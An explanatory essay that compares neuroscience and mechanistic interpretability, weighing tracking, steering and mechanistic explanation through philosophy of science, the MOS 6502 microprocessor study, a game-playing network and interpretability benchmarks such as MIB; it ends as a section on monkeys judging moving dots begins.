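# What counts as understanding a brain or a trained neural network: tracking, steering and mechanistic explanation

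## Three standards for understanding a complex system

Brains and artificial neural networks both consist of many simple connected units whose joint activity produces complicated behaviour. Neuroscientists study brains by recording and disturbing the activity of nerve cells. Researchers in a younger field, mechanistic interpretability, study artificial networks in much the same way. These networks need studying because "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn", as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts it. Both fields have many findings about the insides of their systems, but much less agreement on when such findings amount to understanding.

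Luigi Petrucco is a neuroscientist whose doctoral work described a circuit for heading direction in larval zebrafish. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* is his undated essay, revised in 2026, on whether neuroscientists can understand large language models (LLMs), which are networks trained to predict text. His answer depends on what understanding means. He says yes if it means finding internal variables that track the environment and behaviour, and "definitely" if it means occasionally finding robust ways to steer those variables and so change behaviour. He says "surely not" if it means explaining how an outcome follows from initial conditions as clearly as we can explain how turning a key starts an engine. He adds that the answer should probably be the same for brains and for language models.

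The two favourable answers rest on real achievements. Neuroscientists have found cells that respond to the actress Jennifer Aniston, neurosurgeons can evoke vivid experiences with tiny electrical currents, and experimenters can erase selected memories in animals. Interpretability researchers have found millions of interpretable features in language models and can change a model's behaviour by turning some of them up or down. Petrucco contrasts these successes with a well-known study in which the same methods revealed little about a microprocessor, but he considers the comparison misleading. He does not say whether the full account is missing only for now or can never be given.

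### Gauge, throttle and combustion

A petrol car illustrates all three standards. *Tracking* means that some part of a system's internal activity varies reliably with a state of the world, the task or the behaviour. The car's fuel gauge meets this standard because its needle falls as the tank empties, although moving the needle by hand doesn't add petrol.

The throttle allows *steering*, which means changing a system's behaviour in a predictable direction by altering its internal activity. Opening the throttle lets more air into the engine, and the engine speeds up. A driver can hold a steady speed this way without knowing how the engine works.

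A *mechanistic account* describes the parts, what each does and how they interact, in enough detail to show how given conditions produce the outcome. In the engine, a piston draws in air and fuel and compresses the mixture, a spark ignites it, the expanding gas drives the piston down, and a crankshaft turns that motion into rotation. Someone who knows this can predict the effect of a dead spark plug without having seen one. The account also explains why the throttle works (more air allows more fuel to burn on each stroke) and why the gauge has no influence on speed.

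Meeting one standard does not guarantee meeting another. Reading the gauge does not let someone control the engine, and people can use the throttle without knowing anything about combustion. A good mechanistic explanation does not always provide control either, since astronomers can explain how a star burns but cannot adjust it.

### Neurons, trained networks and the experimenter's tools

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons through contact points, or synapses. Some of these signals excite the cell and others inhibit it. When the combined input passes a threshold, the neuron fires a brief electrical pulse, a spike, which travels on to further cells. For many purposes neuroscientists ignore the individual spikes and work with firing rates. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, write the usual simplification as

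nᵢ(x) = N[ Σⱼ aⱼᵢ nⱼ(x) + b ]

Here nᵢ(x) is the firing rate of neuron i in response to a stimulus x. The sum adds the firing rates of the neurons j that connect to neuron i, each multiplied by the connection strength aⱼᵢ, and b is a constant. N is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns every negative value into zero. Without N, a series of these steps would reduce to a single weighted sum, so adding layers would gain nothing. Units in a standard artificial network follow the formula exactly. Real neurons follow it only roughly, and Cao and Yamins treat it as a provisional abstraction.

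In an artificial neural network, the connection strengths are called weights, and a unit's output on a particular input is its activation. A network is *trained* when a learning procedure, rather than a designer, has set its weights. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) describes this process for language models. The weights start out random. The model predicts the next word of a text, and a separate algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. This happens trillions of times, with little involvement from the researchers.

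Experimenters use a few basic tools to study both brains and artificial networks. Recording means measuring activity while the system works. Probing means fitting a simple model, often just a weighted sum, that reads a chosen variable from the recorded activity, such as the position of an object in a picture. Cao and Yamins explain that weighted sums are preferred because the next neurons along can do little more than form a weighted sum themselves, so they could also pick up the information such a probe extracts. Lesioning (called ablation in artificial networks) means removing or silencing a part to see what stops working. Stimulation means increasing activity, with an electric current or a pulse of light in a brain, or by adding numbers to the activations of a network.

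A neuroscientist usually records from a small fraction of an animal's neurons, whereas an interpretability researcher can read every weight and activation in a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can also observe a network exactly, repeat experiments perfectly, and intervene anywhere at any moment. They still conclude that we understand each part but not the system. Trott, in *In cautious defense of LLM-ology*, similarly writes that a matrix of numbers "doesn't tell us much on its own". If Petrucco is right to give brains and language models the same verdict, a shortage of data cannot fully explain why we lack a mechanistic account.

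### What philosophers count as explanation

The philosopher James Woodward holds that to explain an outcome is to show what it depends on. On his view, a good explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Thompson (2021) summarises this view for neuroscientists in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, and Woodward (2014) applies it to the nervous system in *Explanation in Neurobiology*. On this account, X is causally relevant to Y if and only if one can change Y by intervening on X, and the intervention must not reach Y by a route that bypasses X. For example, a current meant for one brain area may also excite fibres that merely pass through it, in which case a change in behaviour would not show that the area itself affects the behaviour.

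On Woodward's account, clean steering explains at least a little. For example, the position of a car's throttle explains its speed. Tracking alone doesn't explain anything, since a falling barometer tracks an approaching storm but pushing its needle down doesn't cause one. Woodward requires much more of a model of a mechanism, including separate parts that one can change independently and a description of how the output would vary if any of them changed.

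Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver made mechanisms central to the philosophy of biology in 2000. They defined mechanisms as entities and activities whose organisation produces regular changes "from start or set-up to finish or termination conditions" (quoted in Franklin-Hall's *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, 2016). This is very nearly Petrucco's third standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) notes that later definitions dropped "regular" to include mechanisms that work only once. It also lists patterns of correlation among the things that are not mechanisms, so tracking fails by this account too.

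Steering is less simple, because mechanists recognise two kinds of causal explanation. An etiological explanation cites what led up to an event, for example that a balloon expanded because someone heated it. A constitutive explanation describes what goes on inside, in this case that the molecules moved faster and struck the rubber harder. A steering result can provide an etiological explanation of a change in behaviour without providing a constitutive one. Woodward and the mechanists therefore disagree less than one might expect, and Siegel and Craver argue against treating the two theories as rivals.

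Craver proposed *mutual manipulability* as a sufficient condition for belonging to a mechanism. An item meets it if the item is part of the system, some change to its activity changes the behaviour of the whole, and some change to the behaviour of the whole changes its activity. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) illustrates the idea with a roundworm that backs away from a touch on the head. An experimenter can silence a particular touch neuron and see whether the worm still reverses, stimulate the neuron and watch for a reversal, or tap the head and record from the neuron.

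Michael Baumgartner and others objected that the criterion is incoherent, because Woodward's interventions require a cause and an effect that are distinct, while the worm's reversal includes the neuron's firing. Nobody can intervene on the reversal without also intervening on the firing. Craver and colleagues reply by describing the experiments differently. The experimenter intervenes only on the tap that triggers the reversal, then measures both the neuron and the final movement. Together, the experiments show that the neuron lies causally between the tap and the reversal.

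For every case of steering, they also require that the activity the experimenter induces match the natural activity in kind and range. Suppose a tap makes a neuron in a worm fire in oscillating bursts, and the worm turns when the experimenter drives that neuron with a steady train of 80 spikes per second. The neuron tracks the touch and the experimenter can steer the worm, but this does not show that the natural bursts play any part in turning it. When the activity does match, tracking and steering together are good evidence that the neuron is a component of the mechanism. This evidence does not show what the component contributes or how it affects the next one, so a mechanistic account needs more. Meeting the criterion is also not necessary for being a component, because lesioning a part that has a backup may have no visible effect.

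In 2011, David Kaplan and Craver turned the demand for mechanism into a test for models, the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement, or "3M". The variables in an explanatory model must correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between variables must correspond to causal relations between components. A model that gets inputs and outputs right but describes nothing in between is merely *phenomenal*. The gas law is phenomenal when used to explain how warm gas pushes a balloon outwards, because it describes only the fact that the gas does so. By the same test, even an accurate probe explains nothing about how the system works, because its weights come from the experimenter's fitting procedure and need not match any connection in the system. A recipe for steering also fails the test, although it identifies a real cause.

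In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can analyse a machine that processes information. The computational level concerns what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level concerns how it represents inputs and outputs and the steps that turn inputs into outputs. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps. For a shop till, the computational level is adding up the prices, because the customer owes their sum. The algorithmic level might be adding digit by digit and carrying, and the implementation level might be gears or transistors.

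Applied to trained networks, Marr's scheme shows that the missing level is the algorithm, which interpretability researchers are trying to find. The implementation consists of matrix multiplications on computer chips, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that we know essentially everything about it. They distinguish two ways in which an explanation can fit a network. It is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values also match the network's activations, layer by layer. Two tills can agree on every total while one carries digits and the other looks up sums in a stored table, and only a comparison of their intermediate steps would reveal the difference. For someone who follows Marr, tracking offers candidates for the representations and steering helps to test them, but an explanation has to give the algorithm and connect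 it to its purpose and its hardware, so a complete list of the weights is not enough.

The philosopher Henk de Regt considers the person who is supposed to understand, whom these accounts mostly leave out. He distinguishes between the feeling of understanding, understanding a theory and understanding a phenomenon. For him, understanding a theory means being able to use it, which depends on the skills of the scientists using it and can change over time. He associates this ability with a theory's intelligibility and regards it as necessary for understanding the phenomenon. On his view, a correct mechanistic account that nobody could use would give no understanding, and neither would a probe or a steering technique without a usable theory behind it.

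Thompson accepts the distinctions but puts explanation first. If aliens sent us a true explanation that no human could follow, it would still be true. The feeling of understanding is also a poor guide to whether we understand, and Thompson cites Craver's warning that "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding". The warning is quite relevant to interpretability research, which gives features neat English labels.

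### How much detail an explanation needs

In 2013, Arnon Levy and William Bechtel attributed to the mechanists the view that adding detail always improves an explanation, and other philosophers repeated the charge. This view may seem to follow from the requirement that an explanation mirror the parts of a mechanism. It would be awkward to hold, because it would make the best model of a system the system itself. Thompson quotes an old remark to this effect, that the best model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one.

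The critics held instead that some explanations work by leaving out the mechanism's details. For example, neurons with very different molecular make-up can show the same relation between input current and firing rate. To explain why, the philosopher Lauren Ross appeals to one abstract mathematical model to which all neurons of this class reduce. The model explains the shared behaviour by showing that the molecular differences do not affect that behaviour.

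Craver and Kaplan replied in 2020 that they had never held that more detail always makes an explanation better. The 3M requirement is only that *some* details are necessary. An explanation needs the relevant details, and which details are relevant depends on why one thing happened rather than another. A complete explanation would contain all the factors that bear on that difference and nothing else, so it would omit the colour of the engine block, however accurately described. Craver also grants, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy and that scientists have good practical reasons to omit things. His position therefore does not imply that the best model of a cat is the cat itself. Whether abstract models like the one Ross discusses can satisfy 3M is an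 open question.

The reply still gives a working scientist no way to tell whether a description has left out too much. As a test, Cao and Yamins require the model to be *runnable*, meaning that it produces the behaviour in question when given new inputs of the kind the real system receives. The inputs must be new because a summary of old data would otherwise pass. Passing the test can require restoring a surprising amount of detail. For example, a model that reduces each area of the visual cortex to a single box almost certainly has too little detail to recognise anything in an image.

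Cao and Yamins add a rule for comparing a model with a brain. No two monkeys have the same neurons, so neuroscientists already need a way to translate between animals. For the higher visual areas, they often assume that a weighted sum of neurons in one monkey can predict each neuron in another. Cao and Yamins ask that the translation from model to brain follow the same principles. By these criteria, they argue, some deep networks are reasonably good mechanistic models of the part of the primate visual system that recognises objects.

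Many neuroscientists would call this replacing one black box with another. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, think the disagreement arises mostly because people expect different things from an explanation. A network that captured the order of processing stages in the visual system but misrepresented what happens at each stage would explain something but leave much unexplained. Prediction alone does not establish whether a network explains the visual system, and Zador (2026), in *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, compares relying on prediction to a thousand years of epicycles in astronomy.

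Every trained network is a runnable model of itself, so it passes the runnable test as its own explanation. The test rules out explanations with too little detail but not those with too much. Cao and Yamins also require that a person be able to manipulate the explanation in thought, and this requirement matters more than the runnable test when the explanation is of a network with billions of weights.

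### Why the distinctions matter for interpretability research

People who study trained networks seldom say which of these standards they are aiming for. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) observes that researchers rarely specify their objective in interpreting a network, so it is unclear what counts as a valid explanation. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

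The choice of standard has practical consequences. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms. Their example is CLIP, a network that matches images with text. CLIP classifies an apple as a phone if the apple has a label reading "phone" stuck on it. A method that highlights influential parts of the image will point to the label, but it does not explain why CLIP goes by the label rather than the fruit. Researchers then found units inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This partial mechanistic account made the error easy to explain and let them predict how CLIP would treat other labels.

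Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the field needs philosophers' distinctions. They dispute the idea that every network has a single true decomposition into parts. Researchers often look for parts with sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as combinations of many candidate features, only a few of them active at once. Depending on the experimenter's settings, a sparse autoencoder returns a few broad features or many narrow ones. Williams and colleagues argue against the usual view that this variation is a defect hiding the correct list. They point out that mechanisms sit inside other mechanisms, as ion channels do inside neurons, and argue that the best level of description depends on what one wants to explain or control.

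Ayonrinde and Jaburi disagree with the pluralists. They argue that each network has one ideal explanation in terms of its own learned structure, and that an interpretation is good to the extent that it matches that explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives the pluralists some support, since it notes that features that permit steering do not form a unique decomposition and so leave the mechanism underdetermined. But pluralism about levels has a limit, because if two descriptions at the same level predict different results from the same ablation, at least one of them is wrong, whatever purpose it serves.

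Williams and colleagues also object that researchers use the word "feature" sometimes for a pattern of activity inside the network and sometimes for the thing in the world that the pattern corresponds to. Philosophers call the pattern the vehicle of a representation and the thing its content. Using one word for both makes it hard to separate the question of which contents a network represents from the question of what form their vehicles take.

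Research on language models illustrates the difference between information that a system carries and information that it uses. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell showed that they could often predict whether a statement was true by applying a probe to a language model's activations, and they described this as extracting the model's belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such probes generalised poorly, and argued that a state counts as a belief only if it drives behaviour in a way that fits its content. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built new datasets and tested whether models used the information by intervening on the activations and checking whether the outputs changed accordingly.

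Interpretability researchers might be able to do this philosophy themselves. Williams and colleagues concede that some already do, but think it takes training and knowledge of a literature that most of them have not read. Their evidence is a handful of fruitful exchanges, which they describe as exceptions. These exchanges show that the distinctions are useful more clearly than they show that philosophers are needed. With the truth probes, someone had to ask whether the model used the information, but anyone who distinguished tracking from steering could have asked that.

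## A video-game chip studied with the methods of neuroscience

It is hard to judge how much a method has revealed about a brain or a language model, because nobody can look up how either one works. A machine that people designed makes a better test, because its designers know how it works. Yuri Lazebnik studied how cells kill themselves, in a field that published about 10,000 papers a year but seemed to understand its subject less as facts accumulated. He suspected a flaw in the field's approach, and remembered a mathematics teacher's advice to test an approach on a problem with a known solution. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002), he imagined his fellow biologists trying to repair a broken transistor radio.

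His biologists obtain a large supply of working radios. They sort the hundred or so parts into families by shape and colour, then remove parts one at a time to see what happens. One researcher happens to remove the wire that connects the radio to its aerial, and the music stops, so the researchers name the aerial the Most Important Component. A rival laboratory finds that some radios need a graphite part instead. The two camps argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which part the radio needs.

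Lazebnik's test of understanding is whether all this information would let the biologists repair the radio. They could find a single burnt-out part, since it would look different from its counterpart in a working radio, but they could not fix a radio with several parts out of tune, because mistuning changes neither the parts' appearance nor their connections. A trained repairman could, and Lazebnik attributes this to the engineers' circuit diagram, which uses standard symbols and gives the electrical value of each part.

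Repair is an imperfect test of understanding, because someone can replace a burnt part without knowing what it does. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, makes a similar point about diagnosis. His imaginary neuroscientists compare 25 normal computers with 25 whose disk controllers are broken, and learn to recognise the fault from a weakened correlation between two regions. They can then diagnose other computers without knowing how they work.

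### The chip and how it works

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out the thought experiment on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. An earlier team had removed the chip's packaging with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon and traced the connections of 3,510 transistors, which are electrically controlled switches. The simulation built from this work gives the state of every transistor at every moment and is accurate enough to run the original games.

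Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording treated the simulated chip as an animal and three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours. They ran each game for ten seconds and recorded it starting up without a player, because the simulation was too slow to play and nobody had yet reconstructed the hardware for the controls.

Computer science students learn how such a processor works. It repeats a simple cycle that begins when it fetches an instruction from memory. A decoder converts the instruction into electrical signals that turn other parts of the chip on or off. If the instruction is to add two numbers, these signals make the arithmetic unit add the contents of two registers, which are small stores that hold one byte each. The chip then keeps the result in a register or writes it to memory.

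Engineers know how each of these parts is built. The arithmetic unit contains an adder made of one-bit adders, each of which takes two binary digits and produces a sum and a carry. A one-bit adder is made of logic gates, such as the NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1, and each gate is made of a few transistors.

This is a mechanistic account, and it covers all of Marr's levels. It leaves out most of what the individual transistors do, as Craver's view of relevant detail would allow. Jonas and Kording could therefore compare each method's results with an account they already had.

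### What each method found

Jonas and Kording started with the wiring diagram. They had earlier published an algorithm that sorts the cells of a nervous system into types by their connections, and had tried it on the part of the chip that contains three registers. It found several types of transistor. One type stores digital state, two others mostly turn a 1 into a 0 or a 0 into a 1, and another controls the flow of data between the registers and a shared data line. Physically, the chip has only one type of transistor, so these "types" reflect positions in the circuit. They correspond to real roles, which makes this one of the better results in the study, but they don't reveal what the registers are for. The simulation also depends on the wiring diagram, so Jonas and Kording had a perfect runnable model of the chip before they began, but they still needed a way to understand it.

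Next they lesioned every transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Of these lesions, 1,565 had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two and 186 stopped only one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) Each transistor helps to carry out some simple general function, such as addition, and a game fails if it needs that function while starting up. The results therefore don't show that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors, as a neuroscientist might conclude. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" and expect that it would not carry over to other games. The lesions did identify real causes, since the game fails when the transistor is lesioned, but this doesn't mean that the transistor is there for the sake of the game.

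Neuroscientists often describe a cell by its tuning, which is how its firing rate varies with some property of a stimulus. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike, and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors showed strong tuning, some with a single clean peak. Jonas and Kording show five examples, and they know from the chip's design that none of the five is directly connected with pixel brightness. The transistors' activity tracked brightness without indicating their role, probably because both activity and brightness changed from one stage of the game to the next.

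Measures of the chip's collective activity closely resembled those from brains. Pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, yet larger groups switched together in ways that independent parts would not, as neuroscientists had also reported in nerve cells. Jonas and Kording averaged the switching within regions of the chip to imitate local field potentials, which are recordings of the averaged activity near an electrode. Different regions had different rhythms, and the strength of the signal varied with frequency roughly as a power law. The chip's rhythms are by-products of its computation, whereas some neuroscientists take regional rhythms in the brain as a clue to communication between areas, and such power laws as a sign that the brain keeps itself near a critical point.

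*Testing our tools* (2016), a blog post about the preprint, further concludes that if an ordinary digital processor produces brain-like data, such data cannot show that brains are *not* digital computers. The data can't show that they are, either, and any measure that gives the same result for both systems is weak evidence about how either one works.

Jonas and Kording then used Granger causality to look for influences between five regions of the chip. This method compares two ways of predicting a signal Y, the first from its own past alone and the second from its own past together with that of another signal X:

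Y(t) = Σₖ aₖ Y(t−k) + error

Y(t) = Σₖ aₖ Y(t−k) + Σₖ bₖ X(t−k) + error

X "Granger-causes" Y if the second equation, with its coefficients refitted, predicts Y better than the first. The method correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator (a register that holds the results of arithmetic) and that the decoder affects the chip's status bits. But it also showed communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's obvious influence on the registers. Nobody could have separated the true links from the false ones without the chip's design to check against. On Woodward's account, none of these links would yet count as causal, because the method involves only prediction, not intervention.

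The final method was dimensionality reduction, which summarises the activity of many units by a few time courses. Jonas and Kording used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each transistor's activity as a weighted mixture of a few shared signals, with no negative values in the weights or the signals. They extracted six signals and compared them with 25 known signals inside the chip. Two of the six matched opposite phases of the clock that times the chip, and another matched the read-write signal, which indicates whether the processor is reading from memory or writing to it.

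All three matches are correct, and they were the study's clearest success at tracking, but that success depended on prior knowledge. The study used six signals because that number gave the most interpretable result, and the matches could be named only because the list of 25 was available. Even with the names, the clock and the read-write signal explain very little about how the processor adds two numbers or carries out a program. The study did not test steering, since the only behaviour it scored after an intervention was whether the first picture appeared.

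### Objections to the comparison

One complaint is that starting a video game is a poor choice of behaviour. A game uses many of the chip's functions at once, so researchers can learn little about the lesioned part from the game's failure to start. Jonas and Kording largely agree, and think lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation at every step. They reply that neuroscientists face the same problem, because even a simple laboratory task engages an animal's attention, several senses and much else.

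One objection is that a competent experimenter would also control the inputs. Someone studying an unknown chip could load one short program that only adds and another that only copies, then compare the activity. Jonas and Kording left this out because nobody can load arbitrary code into an animal. They concede that controlling the code would make lesions far more meaningful, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. Their claim is therefore narrower than the title suggests. They conclude that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but would not do so with their current approaches. The objection is stronger for trained networks, where researchers can choose every input.

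Brains also differ from chips in many ways, as Jonas and Kording acknowledge. Brains are noisy, do far more in parallel, and evolved rather than being designed. But several of the differences should make the chip easier to study. It has one type of transistor, while the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. The chip also behaves identically every time, and the experimenter can reach every part of it.

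Petrucco's objection in *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* is harder to answer. Engineers deliberately design a computer in independent layers. The chip's designers hardly thought about the games, and the games' programmers needed to know only which instructions the processor accepts, so there is no reason for a particular transistor to correspond to an alien on the screen. A brain or a trained network has no such independent layers. Learning gradually changes its connections according to how well the whole system performs, and Petrucco suggests that this makes internal activity mirror the environment. If so, the methods that failed on the chip may work much better on brains and trained networks.

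The chip study is weaker evidence for this contrast than it seems. Jonas and Kording looked for only one property of the games, pixel brightness, and they compared the six signals from their dimensionality reduction only with signals inside the processor. The Atari stores facts about the game, such as the player's position, on a separate memory chip that they did not record. They might have found more tracking if they had looked there.

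### A network that learned the game

A network that has learned to play one of the same games is a more direct test, because it has no engineered layers. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved one in simulation by selecting networks for their scores at Space Invaders and altering their connections from one generation to the next. The winning network received 12 numbers summarising two frames of the game and chose among six actions. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. It played poorly but had learned something, since its score fell to 175 when the experimenters fed it noise and to 129 when they shuffled its connection weights.

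Fakhar and Hilgetag first lesioned each neuron and each connection separately. Two input neurons appeared essential. Removing neuron 0 along with all 11 of its connections had almost no effect, but cutting only its connection to itself ruined the network's play and did more damage than cutting any other connection.

They then lesioned parts in combination and calculated each part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members:

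φᵢ = average over orderings of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the network's score when only the parts in the set S are intact, and S contains the parts that come before part i in a given ordering. The Shapley value φᵢ is the average difference part i makes to the score across many states of damage, and the values of all the parts add up to the score of the intact network. The number of combinations doubles with every added part, so the researchers sampled 1,000 orderings. By this measure neuron 0 was the *most* important neuron, and a connection from one of the inputs to neuron 0 had a large negative value.

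The researchers solved the puzzle by following the activity along a few connections. Neuron 0 stands for the action "do nothing". The input connection excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. If only the self-connection is missing, neuron 0 becomes overactive and the player freezes. If the exciting input is missing too, or the whole neuron is missing, the player cannot freeze in this way and the network plays normally. Neurologists call this pattern the Sprague effect, in which a second brain lesion partly or fully restores what a first one disrupted. The researchers used Shapley values to decide where to look, but as Fakhar and Hilgetag point out, these values do not reveal what any part computes.

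This result counts against the hope that learning makes lesions easy to interpret, because single lesions were misleading even though no engineer had separated this network into layers. It is not a decisive test of Petrucco's argument, because the network was tiny and evolution added and removed connections, whereas his argument relies on gradual adjustment. He is also more concerned with tracking than with lesions, but tracking has a similar problem. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (2024), Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, including Kording, showed in artificial networks that a unit's activity can be a poor guide to its causal contribution, because later parts of the network transform the signals it sends. Learning may well produce more internal variables that track the world, but a researcher still has to find out what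 each of them does.

### Building networks with known answers

Jonas and Kording also proposed validating methods on complex systems whose workings are already known. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* describes such a test in neuroscience. The researchers simulated two reference circuits, each with areas A and B, fitted network models to the circuits' activity, and used the models to predict the effect of silencing area B. In one circuit, B sends nothing back to A, so silencing it should not change the rate of successful trials. In the other, the rate falls by 3 percentage points. A standard model predicted that every trial would succeed, while models with more realistic biological constraints came much closer to the correct results.

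Interpretability researchers can go further and build networks that run an algorithm they already know. Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer has attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and MLPs, which process the information at each position. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that converts a short human-readable program into the weights of a transformer. For example, the program might report, at each position in a string of letters, what fraction of the letters so far were x. The compiler assigns each step of the program to particular parts of the transformer, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance. Writing these programs is laborious, so *TracrBench* (2024) used language models to write most of its 121 programs.

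Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, object that compiled transformers differ too much from real ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they never store several features in overlapping directions, as trained networks are thought to do. A method could do well on them by exploiting these differences. Gupta and colleagues therefore train new transformers to carry out the compiled algorithms. They run the compiled network on one input, but replace the activity of one part with the activity that part would have on a second input. They make the same swap in the corresponding part of the new network, and adjust the new network's weights until both networks give the same output.

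This is not quite enough, because the new network could do some of the computation in parts that have no counterpart in the compiled one. The researchers therefore also swap activity in those parts and penalise any change in the output. This method produced 86 small transformers with known circuits and realistic-looking weights. Early tests suggest that circuits are harder to find in these networks than in the compiled ones, so training alone does not make a mechanism easier to understand.

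Gupta and colleagues tested five methods of finding circuits on 16 of the networks. They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, scored best, but a faster method based on gradients was statistically indistinguishable from it. With the true connections known, ACDC clearly beat another method, subnetwork probing. An earlier comparison, which relied on circuits that people had found by hand, had rated the two about equal.

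The researchers suggest that even the official circuits may not be entirely correct, because parts outside them affected the output when activity was set to zero instead of swapped. However, zeroing is widely considered unreliable. Producing more such networks is also difficult. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to add 30 programs to the collection. In 21 cases the trained network failed to reproduce its program's behaviour, and one program took too long to compile, which left eight usable networks.

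### A benchmark for interpretability methods

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark that compares methods on four language models and one network with a known circuit. One of its tasks uses sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives an apple to someone, where the correct next word is "Mary". For real language models nobody has the true circuit, so the benchmark measures *faithfulness*, or how much of the model's behaviour survives when only the proposed circuit works normally:

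f(C) = [ m(C) − m(∅) ] / [ m(N) − m(∅) ]

Here m is the strength of the preference for the correct word over the wrong one, C is the circuit, N is the whole network, and ∅ is the network with every part ablated. A circuit that behaves exactly like the whole network has f = 1. The benchmark measures f for circuits of many sizes and reports the average distance from 1, so lower scores are better. For the network with the known circuit, it reports AUROC, for which higher scores are better. The methods scored as follows on the Mary-and-John task.

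| Method | How it rates connections | Known circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | GPT-2 (distance from 1, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | By chance | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact edge patching | Swaps the signal on each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Edge attribution patching | Estimates the effects of all those swaps from gradients | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| The same with integrated gradients (activations) | Refines the estimate in several steps | 0.81 | 0.03 |
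| Uniform gradient sampling | Learns which connections it can remove together | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | Compares the output of one part with the input of the next, without intervening | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Exact edge patching has the best score on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but does worse than chance on the known circuit. The method is slow, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples as a result. They also note that it tests connections one at a time, and the results may not predict the effect of removing several together. Single lesions in the Space Invaders network had the same problem. The table shows that a method can find faithful circuits in one network and fail to recover the true connections in another. It doesn't prove that the GPT-2 circuit is wrong, because the two columns concern different networks.

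Later entries have improved mainly on faithfulness. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report eight new circuit-finding methods from three teams. One team combined the ratings of several existing methods, and another discarded connections whose estimated effect was positive in some samples and negative in others. Both approaches matched or beat the strongest earlier methods on many of the tests. None of the new entries has a score on the known circuit, so it is unclear whether they are also better at finding the right connections.

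A second part of the benchmark tests whether a method can locate a variable inside a model, such as the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. The most successful method, distributed alignment search, trains a set of directions in the model's activations to behave like the proposed variable. In all three models tested, its best layer produced the predicted answer in at least 91% of swaps on simple questions about colours. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's individual units. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) also rates sparse autoencoders as failing on reproducibility, and judges that none of four common families of method is falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict all at once.

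Addition proved much harder. Mueller and colleagues supposed that a language model adding two-digit numbers "carries the one" as schoolchildren do. If so, replacing the model's internal carry in 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47, which is zero, should change its answer from 42 to 32. In Llama 3.1, a model with eight billion weights, the best method produced the predicted answer in 65% of such swaps, and in the smaller Gemma 2 the results were no better than chance. The methods may have missed the carry, perhaps because the model stores it in a form they cannot detect, or the models may add in some other way, without a carry. The benchmark cannot distinguish these possibilities because nobody knows how the models add.

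## Monkeys judging moving dots, and neurons that track a decision without driving it

Neuroscientists, unlike the researchers who studied the microprocessor, have no design to check against when a nerve cell tracks something, so they have to intervene and see whether the behaviour changes. For decades they have done this in monkeys that judge which way a patch of dots is moving.

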